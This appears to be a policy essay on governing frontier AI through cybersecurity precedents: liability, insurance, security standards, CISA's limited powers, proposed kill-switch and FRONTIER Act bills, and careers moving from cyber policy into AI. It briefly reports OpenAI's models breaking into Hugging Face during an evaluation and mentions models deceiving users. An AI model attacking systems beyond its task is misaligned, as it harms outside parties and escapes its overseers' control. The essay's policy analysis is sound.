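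Breach lawsuits mainly targeted the companies that hackers broke into, while the makers of the faulty software mostly escaped liability. We can therefore learn little from this history about what happens when the law makes the developer pay, as SB 1047 would have done. A frontier developer has more control over the risk than a hacked retailer has over a bug in Windows, because it can retrain its model or delay a release. The largest developers may not buy much insurance. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, so they gain directly from reducing their losses, as the fourth firm in the table does. For them, liability could encourage safety even if insurers price AI badly, up to the point where the damage exceeds what they can pay.

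### The defence of liability and insurance

Trout (2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but finished the research before joining.

Trout says cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on certain controls to demand, such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' anxiety in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is evidence that insurance has done something for security, though wide adoption of a control doesn't show that break-ins fell.

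He also argues that insurance premiums can discourage reckless expansion even if they ignore how careful a company is, as long as they rise with its size and the scale of its AI deployment. Such premiums could slow the industry down, but a careful developer would still pay the same as a careless one of the same size.

More broadly, he argues that AI companies already have bad incentives, which insurance could correct. They are racing for an enormous market, and any safety research they fund also benefits their competitors. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover the remaining losses. The last firm in the table has this problem, and a risk-based premium would solve it. An insurer covering the whole industry would also have a reason to pay for research that no single developer wants to fund.

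Nuclear power is Trout's best example. By the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. This was within the right order of magnitude, whereas the latest government report put the figure at once in 20,000. He also points to laws of the 1910s that made American employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though other things changed in those years too. Nobody can recognise an unsafe AI model as easily as a factory inspector could see an unguarded machine.

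Trout doesn't expect insurers to manage this without help. OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face. He wants developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. It would set standards and charge each member according to its risk. If developers refused, the government could make insurance against catastrophes compulsory. He also favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm rather than disputing blame. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, he supports SB 53's transparency requirements.

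Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. But this suggests only that insurers will be willing to sell AI cover, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that the cover will make anyone safer.

Other defenders put liability first. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability, since companies would have little reason to insure against harm they don't have to pay for. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance because developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk. The writer concedes that liability alone won't produce enough safety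 research, since other companies can use the results without paying for them.

There is also disagreement about how strict the liability should be. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which courts can impose liability without proof of negligence. Many legal scholars favour this approach for AI because victims will rarely be able to show what went wrong inside a model. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* objects that these scholars overlook how much expanding liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

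Compensation awards can't deter a company from risking harm that it could never pay for. Noema proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. A bankrupt company can't pay those either, so a court would have to award them after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Judges would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, a calculation that insurers find very difficult.

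### Who answers for an AI agent?

No person chose the target when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he wants AI companies to set out a realistic framework for legal accountability for what AI agents do. He complains that these companies create problems and then write letters asking governments and the security industry to solve them. He sees very little evidence so far that malicious hackers have used the new models to do damage. He thinks it would be absurd if the companies' own models became a bigger threat than criminals and hostile states, though he is cautious about concluding that they have.

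Existing law might cover some of this. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers the same breach between two hypothetical English companies. A negligence claim could fail if the developer had no reason to know about the weakness in its software or to foresee the escape. That defence gets harder to use after each incident, because developers learn what their agents can do. The article also discusses *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case in which the courts held a reservoir's owner liable for flooding a neighbour's mine, even though the water escaped through old workings he didn't know about. If courts extended that rule to AI agents, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

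Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes criminal penalties as well. Damages only transfer money, whereas a criminal court could order a company to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision. Insurers would also be less able to shield companies from the consequences of carelessness. But prosecutors, like plaintiffs, would need a standard for judging whether the harm was preventable.

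### Sixty years of security standards

Until the 1960s, people could protect a computer by locking the room it was in. Then time-sharing allowed several people to use one machine at once, and defence and intelligence agencies had to keep classified data away from ordinary users. According to Baker, many experts concluded that the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. He thinks this is still the closest anyone has come to an answer, despite its poor results.

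The Orange Book was a set of US government criteria for evaluating the security of commercial computer systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the government and vendors invested heavily in the evaluations, then largely abandoned both the criteria and the security model behind them. Evaluating a product only once is also inadequate because researchers may keep finding vulnerabilities in it for years. One-time evaluations of AI models have the same problem, since users keep discovering new ways to make the models misbehave after release.

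NIST's attempt to set federal software standards also ended badly. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi) traces the effort to the Brooks Act of 1965, which told the agency to develop uniform standards for government computing. Ten years later it had published 27, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for counties. Each standard took about three years, or five if NIST worked with an outside industry group. The agency issued another 97 in the following decade, including some on encryption and programming languages, but its influence then faded. Nearly all of the standards are now defunct.

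When the White House brought NIST back to security standards in 2013, the agency took a looser approach. Its frameworks for cybersecurity, secure software development and AI are voluntary guides to managing risk, without concrete measures of success. Lawmakers have still started to use them as legal benchmarks. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a safe harbour from data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework such as NIST's.

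Choi thinks lawmakers are mistaken if they expect the frameworks to supply a single standard of reasonable care. The frameworks accommodate many different practices because software developers don't agree on which are best. The same problem would arise if a developer claimed protection under NIST's AI framework, since a court could find that the developer had followed the framework and still not know whether its model was safe. Choi recommends that lawmakers accept some variety and self-governance in any legal standard, and warns them not to expect a central agency to settle the matter.

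The Federation of American Scientists is more optimistic, and treats NIST's cybersecurity framework as a successful example of voluntary guidance becoming binding law. Governments can test flexible rules cheaply before enforcing them. Ohio's law fits this pattern, but a framework doesn't become more precise when it gains legal importance.

Europe relies on standards even more heavily. IAPP's *A View from Brussels* (2025) explains that both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act have a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume a product satisfies the legal requirements if it meets the official standards that cover them. This gives companies a clear target, but if the standards are poor, regulators will presume that unsafe products comply with the law.

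### Which companies should meet which standards?

Martin argues for stricter standards for critical services than for small firms. In an interview for Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he recalls that fifteen years earlier British guidance in effect made small businesses living from week to week responsible for defending themselves against hostile states, which they could never have done. Large firms in critical industries were easier to regulate. Around 2018, telecoms companies even told the government that it was "asking us nicely to do expensive things" and that they wanted legal rules, as long as they could help write them. Executives could then tell shareholders that the spending was compulsory for them and their competitors.

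For AI, this suggests putting the heaviest duties on frontier developers rather than on a shop that rents a model to answer customers' questions. Martin also thinks governments can set standards for AI early. But early choices reflect what Baker calls the "DNA" of their historical moment, and they are hard to undo. Martin warns that companies can meet every requirement and still neglect what matters most, and that even in cybersecurity it is very hard to show how much harm a given measure prevents.

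Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, compared seven US regimes for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes depended on a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance and penalties for failure. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security appeared. Mitch and colleagues also favour matching requirements to a company's risk and resources, much as Martin does. They then set out four options for frontier developers:

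| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

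These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the options on frontier developers. The enforced standards would come with inspections, government attempts to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues recommend choosing among the options mainly on the basis of how dangerous AI seems and how far market incentives can be relied on to deal with the danger.

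RAND's options aim to protect AI systems from theft, misuse and compromise, and inspectors can assess that protection with methods from ordinary cybersecurity. For example, they can check who has access to a model's weights, or hire hackers to try to steal them. Inspectors have no comparable test for whether a model will behave well in situations its developer never thought of.

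## Does AI need an agency like CISA, and can cyber-policy people move into AI governance?

Enforcing a standard requires an agency with enough authority and staff. CISA is the obvious candidate in US cybersecurity, and one bill in Congress would give its parent department emergency powers over frontier AI.

### What CISA can and cannot order

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and gives security guidance to 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. Its strongest tool is the Binding Operational Directive, an order that every civilian agency must follow. In 2026 one directive gave agencies three days to deal with their highest-risk vulnerabilities, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon runs fellowships that place technical and policy experts in government.

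CISA can't give a bank or a water company an order like that. CIRCIA will eventually require many companies to report incidents, but for most other purposes the agency depends on companies to share information and take its advice. An AI agency built the same way could tell government departments how to use AI safely, but it would have very little power over the companies that develop it.

An agency that relies on persuasion needs experienced people, and CISA has been losing them. By mid-2026 it had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. In September it was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). CISA had more than 3,000 employees at the start of 2025, so the recruits would replace perhaps a quarter of those who left. Meanwhile, the June 2026 executive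 order added to its workload by making it one of three agencies in charge of a classified test of frontier models' hacking ability.

The Cyber Safety Review Board fared worse. The Biden administration set it up to investigate major cyber incidents, much as aviation investigators examine plane crashes, and appointed both officials and private experts. Although the board couldn't force anyone to give evidence, it concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from reading US officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telecoms companies. A board like this would have been useful in July 2026, when the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's models agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

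Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ, the country's digital intelligence agency), described two kinds of public-private partnership in his interview with Microsoft. In the first, committees agree to collaborate and share things, which he says Britain tried for a very long time with little success. In the second, the government picks a particular problem and pays companies to do technical work the market wouldn't provide. Martin is judging his own agency, and he gives no figures for what the money achieved. But the second kind would suit AI safety research, which the market also tends to underfund.

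### Who would be in charge of frontier AI?

The United States already has a small AI body that works partly on CISA's voluntary model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. But the June order gave NIST only a consulting role, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough for the government's scheme to cover. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse that will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and decide which patches are most urgent. Horizon notes that the Treasury had almost no role in AI policy six months earlier. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

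Members of Congress have proposed at least four other arrangements:

| Bill | Who would hold authority | Main power or duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Ordering a developer to slow or shut down a model |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Private companies | Operating an emergency shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The Commerce Department and independent auditors | Overseeing developers' safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
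| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | Testing advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |

None has become law. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since. One of its sponsors still pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Any bill that hasn't passed when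 this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

The two House bills would create very different agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would supervise developers continuously, with heavier duties for larger ones. The Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies, and would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms that Homeland Security could order them to use after an incident such as a loss of control, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). A shutdown would also cut off businesses that depend on the model. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would make the decision, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. An order to a developer also wouldn't affect copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

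Trahan wants AI safety to be Commerce's job so that the work happens "out in the open", outside the national security agencies. Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcome Congress's interest but warn that the word "cybersecurity" can take the place of reasoning about hard policy choices. In *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*, Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of Fidler's law review article on what she calls cybersecuritization. She argues that when policymakers recast a problem such as misinformation or children's use of social media as a security threat, it seems urgent enough to override everything else. They then choose one-dimensional solutions and defer to security specialists, and the public finds it harder to see who chose what and why.

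The abstract doesn't discuss AI, but the June order fits the pattern in some ways, since its main test is classified and concerns hacking. But a model that breaks into another company's computers is a cybersecurity problem, and it would be odd to exclude the security agencies. Fidler's argument is stronger for cases like a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager, where a regulator has to weigh safety against privacy and free expression. Knowing how to defend a network doesn't help much with that.

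An agency with only CISA's powers would therefore be a poor choice for governing frontier developers. If the FRONTIER Act passed, Commerce would have the kind of authority over companies that CISA lacks, but it would need enough skilled staff to use it.

### What cyber-policy people already know

Some of that staff could come from cybersecurity policy. People in that field draft rules, advise companies on following them and coordinate the response when something goes wrong. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, companies' cybersecurity lawyers translate between legal and technical requirements, advise on risk frameworks, and deal with regulators, law enforcement and senior executives. A quick search of LinkedIn found more than 1,000 such jobs.

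A frontier developer in California needs a lawyer to do very similar work, turning SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident into instructions that engineers can follow. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. Someone who has handled data breaches will have made decisions like this with incomplete facts and nervous executives.

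Experience drafting rules is useful too. Anyone who worked on CIRCIA has seen how hard companies will fight over a definition. New York has put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces the state's cybersecurity rules for financial firms.

### What they would have to learn

Cyber-policy people often know roughly how software works, but that knowledge can mislead them about AI. Engineers write an ordinary program line by line, and when it fails they can look for the faulty line. They make a language model by training it to predict vast amounts of text, then training it further to favour the kinds of answer they want. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so testers have to run the model on many tasks and count how often it responds in a given way.

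Counting a model's failures requires some statistics. Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous advice 100 times and it refuses every time. If the trials are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a million such requests a day, that would mean up to about 30,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the testers' questions resemble those of real users. An official who treats "no failures in testing" as being as conclusive as "patch installed" will be too confident.

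Harm without an attacker is less familiar to people from cyber policy. A man might ask a chatbot about his chest pain, receive false reassurance and stay at home. With no intruder to shut out, the regulator has to ask how the developer tested the chatbot's medical advice, what error rate would be acceptable and whether the man would otherwise have called a doctor. Medicine and consumer protection offer more guidance on those questions than cybersecurity does.

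Responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face required knowledge of both cybersecurity and AI. An experienced incident team would know how to contain an intrusion, preserve the logs and warn anyone else affected. It would also be used to unreliable logs, because human hackers tamper with them too. But to explain why OpenAI's models had attacked another company, investigators also needed to understand the evaluation the models were taking and how training might have affected their approach to it.

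Horizon expects technical and policy jobs in AI to overlap more and more, with scientists giving policy advice and policy staff needing to know the fundamentals of the technology. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* makes the stronger claim that technical understanding, rather than passion or lobbying, changes policy on chips and AI. Buchanan himself moved from cyber to AI policy, writing two books on cyber conflict before he became the Biden White House's special adviser on AI.

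### Four routes

Martin's career shows that a generalist can reach the top of a technical field. He had spent 17 years in the British government, some of them at the Treasury, and calls himself a "career government fixer" with some national security experience. After Edward Snowden leaked secret documents about GCHQ and its American counterpart, the government asked Martin to help with the policy, legal and media response. He replied that any crisis is over in six months and asked what he should do in the long term. The answer was to help transform GCHQ's cybersecurity work, which led to the new centre. He is now a professor at Oxford and comments on AI. His route depended on a crisis and on an institution that didn't exist yet. AI has had plenty of crises in 2026, and governments are still deciding which institutions to build, so there may be similar openings for people who can run things,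 though few will be at his level.

Oumou Ly moved from cybersecurity into AI more directly. According to LSE's *Advising on our AI future*, she spent four years as a national security aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then did a master's degree in government and a Harvard fellowship on online influence operations. She went on to CISA, where she advised the head of the Cybersecurity Division, and then joined a White House team responsible for the security of digital products and emerging technologies, including AI. The team worked on the National Cybersecurity Strategy and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

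Ly didn't have to leave cybersecurity to work on AI, because AI became part of her team's job. The same thing is happening elsewhere in government. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center sits inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and CISA's Cybersecurity Division houses a partnership with AI companies on cyber defence. Many people may therefore find it easiest to take on AI work in their current office. But these offices mostly deal with hacking and protecting AI companies, so a person could spend years there without learning much about why a model deceives its users or how to test whether it will.

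Tori Westerhoff's background is further from cyber policy. She studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale, worked as a national security consultant and then as a strategist in virtual and augmented reality, and now leads security and safety work on Microsoft's AI Red Team. The team attacks the company's AI products before release to find their weaknesses, while other teams measure how common the problems are and build the fixes. She told Microsoft's interviewer that she got into the work through neuroscience, because manipulating a chatbot has a lot in common with manipulating a person. She is the only one of the four whose job is testing AI systems, and cyber policy didn't prepare her for it.

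### Is anyone hiring?

Horizon wrote in June 2026 that the following six months might be among the best times ever to try public service, since some agencies with important duties under the new order had at most a handful of full-time AI staff. It describes people who know both AI and a security field as extremely scarce, but says that someone who knows only one and will learn the other quickly is "just as needed". That would include cyber-policy people who are willing to learn AI quickly.

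There were real openings to support this. US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists temporarily, was recruiting about 1,000 people, and the June order directed the government to use it to hire more cybersecurity staff. A national security memorandum from about the same time called for a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies could call on when needed. CISA's 250 posts came a few months later.

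But Horizon was advertising its own fellowship, which was too new to have any record of placements. Many of the jobs also involved defending networks against hackers who use AI, which a cybersecurity specialist could do without changing fields. While Horizon was urging people to join the government, the Office of the National Cyber Director was losing some of its AI staff and CISA had just lost a third of its workforce. Many of those who left CISA are presumably looking for the same jobs as the people Horizon hopes to recruit.

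The four routes are even weaker evidence of the odds of making the move. Martin, Ly, Buchanan and Westerhoff all got senior jobs, and nobody interviews officials who spent a year studying machine learning and then couldn't find a post. Martin and Ly also had years of government experience and contacts before they worked in cybersecurity, which probably helped them as much as anything they knew about it.

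Ly advises people to build both a technical and a policy foundation, and to publish their ideas without waiting for permission. For someone already in cyber policy, a sensible first project might be comparing a developer's published safety framework with what SB 53 requires, or running a small evaluation of a public model and writing up the results. Either would take a few weekends and show an employer more than a certificate would.

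Security clearances affect the choice of employer. The intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, and it can take a year or more to get. Someone who already holds a clearance can start much sooner, which is an advantage for people leaving national cyber agencies. Some of the AI work at NIST, the Energy Department and the Treasury is unclassified.

Demand may also shift to another field. Cyber experts are in demand partly because hacking was the first dangerous AI ability to alarm Washington. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects AI's abilities in biology to cause similar alarm soon, though many people doubt it because biological work depends much more on physical laboratories. If he is right, agencies will want biologists, and cyber-policy people who have learned how to evaluate models will have better prospects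 than those who have learned only how models hack.
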